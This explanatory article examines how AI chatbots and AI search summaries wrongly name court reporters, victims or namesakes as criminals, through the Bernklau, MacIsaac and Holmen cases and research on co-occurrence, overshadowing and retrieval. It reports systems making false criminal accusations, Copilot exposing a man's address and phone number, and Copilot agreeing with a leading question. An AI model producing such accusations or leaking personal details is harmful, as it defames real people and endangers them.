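# When AI systems blame journalists, researchers, prosecutors and victims for the crimes they describe

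## What the error is and who it falls on

AI chatbots and AI-written search summaries sometimes name the wrong person as the one who committed a crime. That person may be a journalist who covered the trial, a prosecutor, a victim, or a stranger who shares a surname with the offender. Ordinary court reporting supplies the raw material, since a single sentence often contains several names and one criminal act. Here is an invented example:

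> Anna Keller reports from the regional court, where prosecutor Jonas Brandt said that Peter Lorenz had emptied the savings account of Marta Silva, a widow.

Each of the four people has a different role, meaning what a person did in relation to a crime. Keller is the reporter and Brandt the prosecutor. Silva is the victim. Lorenz is the alleged offender, and only alleged, because the sentence reports a charge and not a verdict. There are three ways to put somebody else in Lorenz's place:

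- Keller emptied the widow's account.
- Brandt emptied the widow's account.
- Silva, the widow, took the money herself.

All of these errors keep the court, the savings and the names the same and change only who committed the crime. A reader who checks the claim about Keller will therefore find a real trial with Keller's name next to it, which seems to confirm the claim.

Misattribution is a statement that ties a real person to an act someone else committed. When the person had another connection with the case, as Keller, Brandt and Silva did, the error is role confusion, in which the system gives that person the offender's role. This happened to the German court reporter Martin Bernklau, whom Microsoft's Copilot described as a child molester. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, the system apparently confused the accused with the reporter. Misattribution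 can also affect people with no connection to the case. In a name collision, the system merges two people with the same or similar names and gives one the other's record.

Fabrication is an accusation with no matching event or offender in any source. ChatGPT's claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, murdered two of his sons seems to be a fabrication. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, the privacy group noyb searched newspaper archives and found no murder case connected with his name. This classification is provisional because nobody outside OpenAI can search all of the model's training data.

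The labels matter because each error requires different evidence. The original article can establish role confusion by showing who did what. A name collision shows up in details that do not fit, such as an age, a town or an occupation. Fabrication is harder to establish because the evidence is a search that found nothing.

### Name collision: the case of Ashley MacIsaac

Ashley MacIsaac is a fiddler from Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, who became famous in the 1990s. He was due to play at the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, on 19 December 2025, but its leaders cancelled the concert. Mixmag's *Venue in Canada cancels gig after AI wrongly identifies artist* repeats MacIsaac's account that the chief wrote to him, "We can't have you in our community due to your past criminal convictions".

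The convictions came from an AI Overview, the machine-written summary that Google often places at the top of its search results. According to Global News' *N.S. fiddler Ashley MacIssac says AI content may have defamed him*, the summary gave MacIsaac convictions for luring someone online, for a sexual assault, for an attempted assault on a minor and for an attack on a woman. It also placed him on the national sex offender registry. None of it was true. His only known criminal charge was for marijuana possession, for which a judge gave him an absolute discharge in 2001.

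The offences were apparently another man's, and the reports differ slightly on how closely his name matched MacIsaac's. The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025) described him as an apparent resident of Newfoundland and Labrador "bearing the same last name". Global News also wrote of a shared last name, while Godin, in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*, wrote of a "similar name". None of the three gave the other man's first name. Reporters would hardly have left out a shared first name, so most likely only the surnames matched. If so, the AI merged the two biographies despite the different first names and MacIsaac's long public career in music.

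The Globe and Mail also found a clue to how the two men were merged. Days after the cancellation, a search for MacIsaac's name alone no longer produced an AI-written biography, but a search for his name plus a town connected with the other man still produced a summary that described him as convicted of sexual assault. Presumably the town's name brought in pages about the other man, and the summary then treated the two as one person. Google's spokesperson said only, in general terms, that problems can arise when its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context".

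MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice in February 2026, seeking at least $1.5 million. According to National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026), he alleged that the AI Overview was defectively designed, that Google was liable for the "foreseeable republication" that led to the cancelled concert, and that the company never contacted him with an apology or a retraction. He also argued that Google should not be less liable just because software, rather than a human spokesperson, published the words.

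Howard Winkler, a defamation lawyer not involved in the case, thought the argument was strong. Canada's Supreme Court held in 2011 that a bare hyperlink to a defamatory page does not publish what is on the page, and search engines have relied on that ruling since. Winkler pointed out that an AI Overview is Google's own summary. MacIsaac ended the suit with a notice of discontinuance on 29 July 2026, as Ridder (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*. The notice gave no reason, and no court ruled on any of the claims.

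National Post found that by May 2026, a search for the Newfoundland man's offences brought up a warning that they had been wrongly linked to the musician. The warning is accurate and better than the original summary, but it also puts MacIsaac's name in the results of a search about another man's sex crimes, as do the many news articles about the mistake.

### How the text comes about

A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, using an enormous number of documents, so that its predictions move closer to the words that actually follow. To answer a question, the model generates a probable next piece, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete, without needing to check a source.

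OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that training text contains examples of fluent language but no labels for true and false. Models can learn regular patterns from these examples, which is why large models rarely misspell a word or leave a bracket open. But the examples are not enough for them to learn rare, arbitrary facts. OpenAI's illustration is a pet's birthday, which nobody could work out from other pets' birthdays. For a model working from memory, whether the Anna Keller of the example was in court as a reporter or a defendant is much the same kind of fact. The research paper behind the post, which has the same title, argues that errors would arise even if the training data contained none, so a model could produce a false statement about Keller even if every article she wrote were accurate.

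A model can also abstain, that is, decline to answer when the evidence does not settle the question. Whether it does so depends heavily on how developers train and grade it. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores slightly higher when only right answers count. But the error rate, in the middle column, matters far more to someone whose name is the subject of the question, and o4-mini's is almost three times as high.

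In AI search tools such as Copilot and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, a language model first retrieves web pages and then composes an answer from them. Google explains in its guide for website owners that its ranking systems pull relevant, up-to-date pages from the search index, and the system then reviews their content and generates a response with links. The model may also issue several related queries at once, which is called query fan-out. For example, a question about a weedy lawn might lead to further searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

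Google presents retrieval as a way to make answers more accurate, and there is good reason to expect it to help, since the model now receives the article itself as input. But the answer can now go wrong at two steps, and the reader sees a single fluent paragraph whichever one fails. The search may return pages about a different person, which is probably what happened with MacIsaac. Or it may return the right pages, such as Keller's own trial reports, and the model may still describe Keller as the defendant.

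### Why people who work on crime may be exposed

The names of reporters, prosecutors, detectives and judges appear alongside crimes in many documents, and often little else about them is available. A court reporter may have a thousand bylines (the line that names an article's author) and no published biography. The hypothesis is that this combination makes them more likely than other people to be wrongly named as the offender.

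Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, offered an explanation for the error in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024). Models learn how often words appear together, he wrote, and after Bernklau's years of court reporting, the words most probably associated with his name are those of the crimes he covered. This explanation relies on co-occurrence, the appearance of two words or names in the same stretch of text, whatever the text says about them. Thorne stated it as the reason for the error, but he had not seen Copilot's training data and could only presume that it included Bernklau's articles. heise online suggested that lawyers, judges and others whose work brings them close to defendants could also be affected, but it didn't name anyone who had been.

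The second half, the lack of other information, has some support from research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* reports that the researchers found evidence of a circuit in Claude that makes it decline questions by default. A familiar name suppresses that circuit. This can happen even when the model has little specific information about the person, and the model then invents an answer. Journalists with much-printed bylines fit this description well, because their names appear often but with few facts about them. However, the experiments tested Claude, not Copilot, and as described they dealt with well-known and obscure figures in general, not with people who work on crime.

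Thorne applied the same explanation to Mark Walters, an American radio host, after ChatGPT falsely said that a gun-rights foundation had sued him for fraud and embezzlement. Walters had never worked for the foundation, and Thorne inferred the association from their similar aims. An explanation that applies whether or not a person's name appeared alongside the crimes is too flexible to predict much. MacIsaac and Holmen had no professional connection with crime, so this kind of exposure cannot explain the errors about them, and the hypothesis at best explains role confusion.

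The known cases are also not a representative sample. Bernklau found the accusations because he typed in his own name to see how Copilot picked up his articles. Journalists have a reason to do that, and they know how to get a story into print. A retired detective or a burglary victim might never look. Nobody can tell from such reports how many court reporters Copilot described correctly.

Inspecting the model afterwards often does not explain why it made a false statement. Simone Stumpf, a professor of responsible AI at the University of Glasgow, said in BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* that even people who help develop these systems often do not know why they produce a particular statement. OpenAI maintains that the statistical mechanisms behind hallucination are understood. Both can be right, since understanding why models err in general does not explain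 why ChatGPT falsely said this man had killed his children.

Comparing reporters would test the hypothesis. If it is right, a reporter who has covered five hundred criminal trials should draw more false accusations than a colleague on the same paper who has covered five hundred football matches. Among crime reporters, those with a full published biography should draw fewer than those who appear online only in bylines. If neither difference appears, the hypothesis is wrong, even if it seems to fit Bernklau's case.

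### What harm can follow

Most of the damage happens when someone reads the text, believes it and acts on it, and the person it names often never finds out. Clifton van der Linden, who studies AI-generated misinformation at McMaster University, told The Globe and Mail that search engines are turning from "information navigators to narrators" and that there is evidence lay users treat AI summaries as authoritative. The leaders at Sipekne'katik seem to have treated one that way.

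That case offers unusually good documentation of lost work. In a public apology quoted by Godin, the First Nation attributed the cancellation to "incorrect information generated through an AI-assisted search". MacIsaac also suspects that the summary cost him an earlier concert in Mexico and perhaps other bookings he never heard about. Those losses are conjecture, and he would have trouble proving them even if they occurred, because promoters seldom write to explain why they decided against an artist.

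People falsely accused by AI systems have described their distress. Bernklau told the German broadcaster SWR that the answers violated his human dignity, according to Futurism's *This seriously violates my human dignity*. Holmen told the BBC he was most scared that someone could read the text and believe it. MacIsaac put off a new date at Sipekne'katik because he did not feel comfortable going there while the false story was still circulating.

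MacIsaac worried that a survivor of sexual assault might confront him, and that a border officer might have put him in jail, but coverage of the three cases mentions no actual threats or detentions. The danger was still plausible, since Copilot also gave out Bernklau's address and telephone number, with a route planner to his home.

The most speculative of these harms is that people may become reluctant to report crimes or testify. A victim who expects court coverage to name her may also come to expect AI systems to blame her for the crime, and decide not to come forward. None of the three men was a victim of or a witness to the crimes that the systems attributed to them, and nothing in their stories shows anyone staying silent for this reason. Finding out whether this happens would require asking people who never filed a report.

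## How training on news text links a name to a crime

Suppose a training corpus contains the archive of Anna Keller's newspaper. Each of her court reports opens with her byline, followed by a few hundred words about a trial. During training, the model predicts those words one at a time from the text before them, which includes her name. Giving "court", "defendant" and "fraud" a higher probability after "By Anna Keller" improves its predictions, so training strengthens the link between her name and those words with every article. So far the link is accurate, because the articles under her name are about trials.

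The problem arises when someone types "Anna Keller was convicted of". Grammatically, little except an offence can follow, and her name raises the probability of the offences she has covered. The model learned this link from articles Keller wrote about a fraud, but it can just as easily use the link to complete a sentence in which she committed one, unless it also learned that she was reporting the fraud.

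Researchers have traced this kind of recall inside language models. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) describes the steps with the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of". A model processes a prompt in layers, each of which revises the numbers that represent every word. In the early layers, the numbers for "Barack Obama" come to encode attributes associated with him. In the middle layers, a mechanism called attention, which lets one position in the text draw on another, carries this information to the end of the prompt. The upper layers then extract the attribute that fits, "Honolulu". If the numbers for Keller's name come to encode "court" and "fraud" in the early layers, "fraud" is the attribute that fits after "convicted of".

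### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is a standard measure of how strongly two things go together in a corpus. It compares how often they appear in the same document with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(name, crime) = log₂ [ P(name, crime) / (P(name) × P(crime)) ]

Here P(name) is the share of all documents that contain the name, P(crime) is the share that are about crime, and P(name, crime) is the share that are about crime and contain the name. A score of zero means the name appears in crime stories as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means it appears less often. Each additional bit doubles the ratio of the actual frequency to the frequency expected by chance.

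In an invented corpus of one million documents, 5% are about crime. Keller's name is in 500 documents, 400 of them about crime, so P(name, crime) is 0.0004, P(name) is 0.0005 and P(crime) is 0.05. Dividing 0.0004 by the product of the other two gives 16, and the base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4 bits. Peter Lorenz, the defendant, appears in five documents, all about crime. His ratio is 20, and its logarithm is 4.3 bits.

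| Person | Documents | About crime | PMI in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keller, court reporter | 500 | 400 | 4.0 |
| Brandt, prosecutor | 60 | 57 | 4.2 |
| Lorenz, defendant | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Silva, victim | 5 | 5 | 4.3 |
| A sports reporter | 500 | 10 | −1.3 |

The reporter's and defendant's scores differ by only a third of a bit. The victim has the same score as the defendant because the same five articles name them both. That score is the highest possible in this corpus, and anyone named only in crime stories gets it, even if they appear in a single article. PMI clearly separates Keller from a colleague on the sports desk, but barely separates her from the people she writes about.

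Raw counts are worse, because Keller appears in 400 crime documents and Lorenz in only five. A system that answered "Who was convicted at the regional court?" with the name most often found in court stories would favour Keller, the reporter, by 80 to one. PMI corrects for this by dividing by how common each name is, but next-word prediction doesn't, because common names really are more likely to come next.

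### What a table of counts leaves out

Neither measure accounts for word order. "Lorenz robbed Silva" and "Silva robbed Lorenz" add the same counts to the table. If language models were only tables of such counts, they would constantly accuse court reporters and could not summarise a trial.

To get roles right, a model has to connect each name to the right verb, including in passive sentences, where the offender may come last or not appear. It also has to recognize that "prosecutor Jonas Brandt said that" introduces a speaker, and that a byline names the writer of everything below it, although a byline often contains no verb. A current chatbot can usually do this when it is given Keller's article. Without the article, it relies on what it stored in training, which may have preserved the roles less well than the names and the topic.

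Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, tested whether word prediction alone produces good representations of roles. They took 94 sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author" and, among other changes, made each one passive ("the author was saved by the lawyer"), which keeps the meaning, or swapped the roles ("the author saved the lawyer"), which reverses it. In all four models, the internal representation of the original sentence was closer to that of the swapped sentence than to that of the passive one. People who rated the same pairs judged the passive sentence to be more similar to the original.

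A second experiment searched the models' hidden layers for any subset of units that encoded roles, and found little. Some attention heads, the components that relate words to each other, did capture roles robustly, but the researchers could test these only in BERT, an older model that reads a sentence in both directions. A model can evidently encode roles without giving them much weight in its overall representation. None of the four models had more than eight billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers), and none had gone through the further training that makes a chatbot, so the results are a weak guide to how a current system would answer. They do show that learning to predict words doesn't automatically make a model represent "who did it" prominently.

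### How far the counts explain wrong answers

Simon Thorne in effect attributed the false claims about Martin Bernklau to co-occurrence overriding the facts. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens with ordinary facts. They chose GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and three smaller models because the models' training corpus was public, so they could count the documents in which two terms appeared together. The questions covered 41 relations, including birthplaces, capitals and owners of companies. When the researchers limited the candidates to answers of the right type, picking the one that shared the most documents with the subject was right about 60% of the time, and GPT-J did no better.

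In 38% of GPT-J's failures, the wrong answer appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. For instance, the model gave London as the birthplace of Tim Mitchell. His name appeared with London in 246 documents and with Detroit, the correct answer, in only 19.

The proportion rose to 95% for facts whose subject and answer hardly ever appeared together. Even poor guesses would produce a high percentage here, because when the right answer shares almost no documents with the subject, nearly any wrong answer will share more. Better evidence is that GPT-J's wrong answers in this group had an average conditional probability of 0.26, meaning that they appeared in roughly a quarter of the documents about the subject, which would be unlikely if the model were guessing at random. Kang and Choi also found that accuracy still followed co-occurrence in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although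 they had to use GPT-J's corpus as a stand-in for OpenAI's.

Correlations like these don't show whether co-occurrence causes a model to learn a fact. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rewriting History* by changing the training data, and found that co-occurrence is one cause but not the only one. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with public training text and saved versions from many points in training. They went back to an early version, replaced the documents in which a fact's subject and object both appeared, and repeated that stretch of training. Accuracy on those facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object. When they instead moved documents containing both to an earlier point in training,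 the model learned more of the facts sooner.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to the problem of roles. In "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", a model has to work out who "she" is. OLMo 2 was more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. Nadkarni and colleagues then swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned the professions, whether or not the pronoun referred to someone in that profession, and the bias shrank. Some of the pronouns did refer to such people, so the experiment does not prove that appearing in the same document is enough to link a pronoun to a profession. But the words around a profession in the training text still affected which person the model chose in a new sentence, and something similar would have to happen in Keller's case.

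Film credits offer an even closer comparison. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. One example they give of an error from association is a model naming a film's producer, who worked on the film in another role, as its director. When ChatGPT was wrong, its answer was more popular than the correct one in about 40% to 70% of cases, depending on the subject. In about 20% to 40% of cases, its answer appeared with the film, song or player in more documents than the correct one did.

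Popularity seems to explain some of ChatGPT's errors well and many others not at all. When it named the wrong director for a film, the median popularity score of its answers, based on links from Wikipedia's language editions, was 5, compared with 21 for the correct directors. In basketball, the wrong cities were typically much more popular than the right ones, with medians of 186 and 75.

Their results on confidence, the probability that the model assigned to its own answer, are more worrying for someone in Keller's position. When ChatGPT answered questions about songs, its confidence rose with co-occurrence more strongly among wrong answers (a correlation of 0.66) than among right ones (0.18). For basketball the relationship almost disappeared. Ni and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they counted Wikipedia documents instead, and they describe their findings as correlational.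 If the pattern for songs holds for crimes, though, an accusation against a reporter with hundreds of court stories would come with higher confidence than one against a stranger.

### Learning which words go together without learning the fact

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, investigated why a model might store an association but miss the relation behind it. They invented facts that no model could have seen, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, and trained existing models on them in two forms. One form stated each fact directly in ten different wordings. The other was a puzzle that gave each of several cities a colour and identified Andoria's capital only by its colour. Counting which words appear together does not solve the puzzle, because the wrong cities appear alongside Andoria as often as Copperton does.

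A model that has learned the fact should give "Copperton" a high probability after "The capital city of Andoria is" and a much lower one after "is not". Training on the puzzles produced this difference, but after training on the direct statements, the two probabilities were nearly equal.

The researchers also tested whether the models could use what they had learned. A direct question asked which animal Copperton is famous for, and a two-step question asked which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for. For the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the percentages of correct answers were:

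| Training | Direct question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct statements | 100 | 58.2 | 38.8 |
| Direct statements, with a reset | 100 | 71.3 | 51.2 |
| Puzzles | 100 | 98.8 | 92.5 |

Testing only the direct question would have made all three methods appear to work perfectly. The 70-billion-parameter version was no better at using the direct statements, scoring 42.5% on multiple choice.

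Zhang and colleagues undid the new training layer by layer and found that co-occurrence was mostly in the middle layers, while the knowledge that the model could use in reasoning was in the lowest third. They based the reset in the table on this finding. After a first round of training, they restored the upper two thirds of the layers to their earlier values, which erased much of the co-occurrence, and then trained the model on the same text again. The reset helped, but rewriting the text as puzzles helped much more. The puzzles also worked with real facts. On questions that combined several recent additions to Wikipedia, Llama scored 74.6% after training on puzzles and 61.3% after training on ordinary statements.

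News consists largely of direct statements, so these results suggest that it is poor material for learning who did what. In the experiment, the direct statements put the right city next to the country, so a model that learned only which words appear together still answered the simple question correctly. But Keller's archive would mislead such a model, because the name that appears with the most crimes belongs to someone who committed none of them. Learning from scratch could also work differently, since the experiment added facts to models that had already finished their initial training.

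### When a common fact overshadows a rare one

A model may have learned both that Keller reports from the court and that Lorenz committed the fraud, and still give the wrong name. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when two facts share most of their wording and one is much more common. In their example, a model prompted for a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un" because "singer" had too little effect compared with "North Korea".

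The court version would have two prompts, "The reporter at the regional court is" and "The fraudster at the regional court is". Suppose that the corpus supports the answer "Keller" to the first prompt 400 times and the answer "Lorenz" to the second five times. Overshadowing occurs when the second prompt also produces "Keller". The measure is

R = P(Keller | fraudster prompt) / P(Keller | reporter prompt)

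If R is zero, the model never gives the reporter's name when prompted for the fraudster. If R is one, the model is equally likely to give her name for either prompt, so the word "fraudster" has no effect.

The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial sequences in which they controlled how often each pattern appeared. R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the ratio between the common and the rare pattern:

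R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

P is that ratio, and α and P₀ are constants fitted to the results. Because the relationship is logarithmic, going from 2:1 to 4:1 adds as much to the error rate as going from 50:1 to 100:1. The 80:1 ratio for Keller and Lorenz is within the range the experiment covered. Errors increased in the same way as the whole prompt got longer relative to the part that distinguishes it. In the court example, that part is one word out of seven. These errors can occur without any false training text.

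R also rose with model size, across models of up to 13 billion parameters, although larger models in Kang and Choi's tests also answered more questions correctly overall. The trend in R may not hold for today's systems, which are far larger and were trained in ways these experiments did not include, but it is a reason not to assume that scale alone will protect Lorenz's reporter.

An earlier paper, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), offers a way to detect the problem before the model generates an answer, using a score related to PMI. The method removes a word from the prompt and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. If removing "fraudster" leaves them almost unchanged, the word had hardly any influence, and an answer that names Keller would not be evidence of who committed fraud.

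### Familiar names and missing facts

A chatbot can avoid these errors by declining to answer, and whether it does depends partly on how familiar the name is. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into simpler signals. One signal became active for players, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and another for those it could not.

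When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" signal, the smallest model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names and also refused when asked about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" signal made it invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

The circuit that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude works in a similar way, and one of their examples shows how it can fail. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When they asked about a less familiar researcher, Claude said it could not name a paper. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, and Claude then gave a plausible answer from his field. If Claude made the same error about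 a court reporter, a plausible answer from the reporter's field would be a crime.

Keller's name may not count as familiar in this sense. Ferrando and colleagues classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between, which could easily include a reporter with a thousand bylines and no biography.

Cheang and colleagues found that errors based on a real association are especially hard to catch. They put 12,293 questions to Llama 3 and Mistral, another open model, and sorted the wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject's name. They measured this by blocking the flow of information from the name to the rest of the prompt and checking how much the output changed. They classed errors as "associated" if the change was large, such as placing Obama's birth in Chicago, a city he has strong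 connections with, and as generic guesses if it was small. Llama produced 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 generic ones.

Existing methods for spotting errors from a model's internal activity worked well on Llama's generic guesses, scoring 0.86 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On associated errors they scored only 0.48 to 0.69. After being trained to decline, the model refused 82% of the questions that had led to generic guesses but only 33% of those that had led to associated errors. The researchers acknowledge that their sorting method accounts for part of the resemblance between associated errors and correct answers, but they also found the resemblance in parts of the model that the sorting did not use.

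Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of answers were generic guesses and 1% were associated errors, compared with 34% and 14% among the most viewed. But page views are a poor measure for someone like Keller. She may have no Wikipedia page, which would place her in the lowest group, yet her name could appear in the training text often enough to rank her near the top. If frequency in the text is what matters, she would be exposed to the kinds of errors models make about famous people, without the biography that helps models answer correctly about them.

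### From birthplaces to convictions

These experiments tested birthplaces, capitals, films, songs and facts about made-up cities, not who committed a crime, so applying their results to criminal roles is an inference. Most of their questions also had a correct answer that the model could have given. "Anna Keller was convicted of" has no correct completion, so the model has to reject the premise, which is a different task from choosing Detroit over London. Developers may also train chatbots to be more careful about crimes than about birthplaces, which would make this error rarer than the measured errors about ordinary facts.

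The retraining method in *Rewriting History* could test the missing step. OLMo's training text is public, so researchers could find the court reporters in it, remove the bylines from crime stories by half of them, and repeat part of the training. They would then compare the probability OLMo gives to an offence after "was convicted of" for the two groups. If it fell for the reporters whose bylines were removed and stayed the same for the others, the bylines would be a cause. A similar change to reports of sports matches would show whether the effect is specific to crime stories or occurs with any byline. Even a clear result would not settle what caused Copilot's mistake about Bernklau, because Copilot also searches the web and could have made the mistake when reading the pages it found.

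## How AI search turns a byline or credit into an accusation

An AI search system can describe Anna Keller incorrectly even when it retrieves her own trial reports, which show that she was the reporter. Other software processes the reports before the model receives them, and it can keep her name but drop the information that she wrote them.

### From the web page to the answer

Microsoft and Google have not published the full designs of Copilot, AI Overviews and AI Mode. The steps below are typical of such systems, but a particular product may combine or reorder them.

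An AI search starts with a query, which the user no longer always writes alone. In WNYC's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?*, Google's Liz Reid describes a search box that offers AI-written suggestions to help people word a question. If someone types "Anna Keller" and the system's follow-up queries add "court" or "trial" because those words often appear with her name, the search has already shifted from her to her subject matter. According to The Decoder, Google admitted in 2024 that its AI search sometimes misunderstood queries.

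A search for a name matches a byline as readily as a headline. Most results for a footballer will be about the footballer, but nearly all the results for Keller will be articles she wrote about other people. Many systems also search by meaning. They turn the query and each passage into a list of numbers, then choose the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. If those numbers capture topics better than roles, as Denning and colleagues found for the representations inside four language models, a passage by Keller about a fraudster will have similar numbers to one that describes Keller as a fraudster. They did not test search systems, so this is only a possibility.

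On the page itself, layout tells a human reader who Keller is. Her name stands in small type under the headline, and an illustrator's name runs along the edge of a picture. Many news sites also include hidden labels for search engines, such as an "author" field. Software that reduces the page to plain text can lose both. Suppose the headline is "Widow loses savings to fraudster", the next line is Keller's name without the word "by", and below it is a drawing by a man called Paul Stein. The plain text might begin:

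> Widow loses savings to fraudster Anna Keller Illustration Paul Stein The 48-year-old admitted emptying the account.

Every word comes from the page, but the result accuses Keller because the headline and byline run together as one sentence. It also puts Stein's name directly before "The 48-year-old". A current model would probably get this right if the text included a line break or the word "by", so the risk depends on small details of how each site writes its pages and how each system extracts their text.

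Splitting the article into passages can cause a different problem. Keller's name appears only at the top of her article, so a search for her name retrieves the opening passage. If the article first names Peter Lorenz in its fifth paragraph, his name may fall in a passage that the system never gives to the model. The model then receives a description of a crime, an unnamed offender, and Anna Keller's full name. Some systems copy the title and author onto every passage, which helps if the name is still labeled as the author's but makes the problem worse if the label is lost.

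The model now has to write a few sentences about Keller from passages about a fraud. A good answer would be that she is a court reporter who covered the case. But a short biography needs facts about Keller, and most of the facts in the passages are about the fraudster, so the model may attribute them to her. The association between her name and crime in the training data, which pointwise mutual information measures, makes this mistake more likely.

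Finally, a link does not guarantee that the linked page supports the sentence. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis collected AI Overviews for 55,393 queries and split them into 98,020 claims, according to a blog post by the company Something Inc. They found that the source Google cited did not support 11.0% of the claims. Some of those claims may still be true, so this is not a rate of false statements. In Keller's case, a relevant link might mislead readers more than an irrelevant one, because it would lead to a real article with her name on it about a real fraud.

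Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Fix AI Mode Bug Where It Changes Title Links* (2026) reports that AI Mode was replacing the titles of linked pages with just a person's name. Google's Rajan Patel confirmed that this was a bug. Someone who sees a link labeled only "Anna Keller" can't tell whether the page is by her or about her.

### Asking about a person: Martin Bernklau

Martin Bernklau covered trials at the Tübingen district court for decades, then turned to arts journalism and his own culture blog. In 2024, after seeing an advertisement for Copilot, he typed in "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen". He recounts the answers in a German television report, which has an English transcript on the video platform alugha. One answer described a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau from Tübingen who faced charges of abusing children and wards. Another described a 37-year-old Martin Bernklau from Rastatt as a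 drug addict, escapee and hostage-taker with a criminal record. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* adds another description, of an unscrupulous undertaker who exploited grieving women.

Copilot's answers gave Bernklau's age as both 54 and 37. They look like pieces of several court reports, each with the defendant's age and offence intact and Bernklau's name added. heise online says Bernklau had covered all these defendants' cases. German newspapers usually leave defendants unnamed and write something like "a 54-year-old man", so Bernklau's may well have been the only full name in many of his articles. That would explain the odd wording of Copilot's answer, "A 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau", which reads like a newspaper's description of an unnamed defendant with a name inserted. This is an inference, because Microsoft has not released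 the pages Copilot used.

Copilot falsely attributed the crimes to him but gave out his real address and telephone number. German law requires most people who run a website to publish a postal address on it, so his blog is a plausible source. If so, Copilot had found at least one page about the right man and combined it with pages about several others.

Bernklau then asked whether he was really a convicted father. Copilot answered yes and expressed regret that "someone with such a criminal past" had a family. His question already contained the accusation, and chatbots tend to accept what users suggest. Developers train them partly on human ratings, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research showing that raters prefer responses that agree with them. Whether or not this training produced the "yes", Bernklau could not verify Copilot's claim by asking Copilot to confirm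 it.

Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the public prosecutor's office in Tübingen declined to press charges, reasoning that no crime had occurred because no real person had made the accusations. He had brief success with data protection officials. In a broadcast interview on Dailymotion, an Australian journalist who had spoken to Bernklau said that the officials contacted Microsoft's European headquarters in Dublin, which promised to look into it. The accusations disappeared, but three days later, according to the television report, Copilot was generating the same stories again. When the broadcaster asked Microsoft about the case, the company pointed to its terms of use, which exclude liability for Copilot's answers.

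By September 2024 the answers had improved. Simon Thorne wrote in Nieman Lab that Microsoft had set up an automatic reply explaining the error and making clear that Bernklau was not guilty. But when a writer at The Decoder asked Copilot about him, it gave an answer based on a report by the broadcaster SWR, and Perplexity, another company's AI search service, gave a similar one. Microsoft could not have fixed Perplexity, so news coverage alone was apparently enough to produce a correct answer there. Copilot still linked to unrelated videos of the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem. Only the fourth video was from Bernklau. A correct answer can evidently come with useless citations, so checking the links is a poor guide to whether the text is right.

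News coverage of an AI error can also prolong it. After AI Overviews recommended putting glue on pizza, Fortune (2024) reported The Verge's finding that a search for how much glue to add still returned the advice, now citing a Business Insider article about the error. An article that corrects a false claim has to repeat it, and an AI system can then repeat the claim without the correction. Bernklau's name used to appear in the news mainly in the bylines of his own reports, but coverage in several countries now mentions it alongside those crimes.

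Later in 2024, Bernklau told the Australian journalist that Copilot had stopped answering questions about him. heise online had described why a company might do this. Developers can block output about a person who complains, but according to OpenAI, such a block affects everything about the person, not only the false part. Bernklau had wanted to know how Copilot picked up his arts reviews, and a complete block would hide those too.

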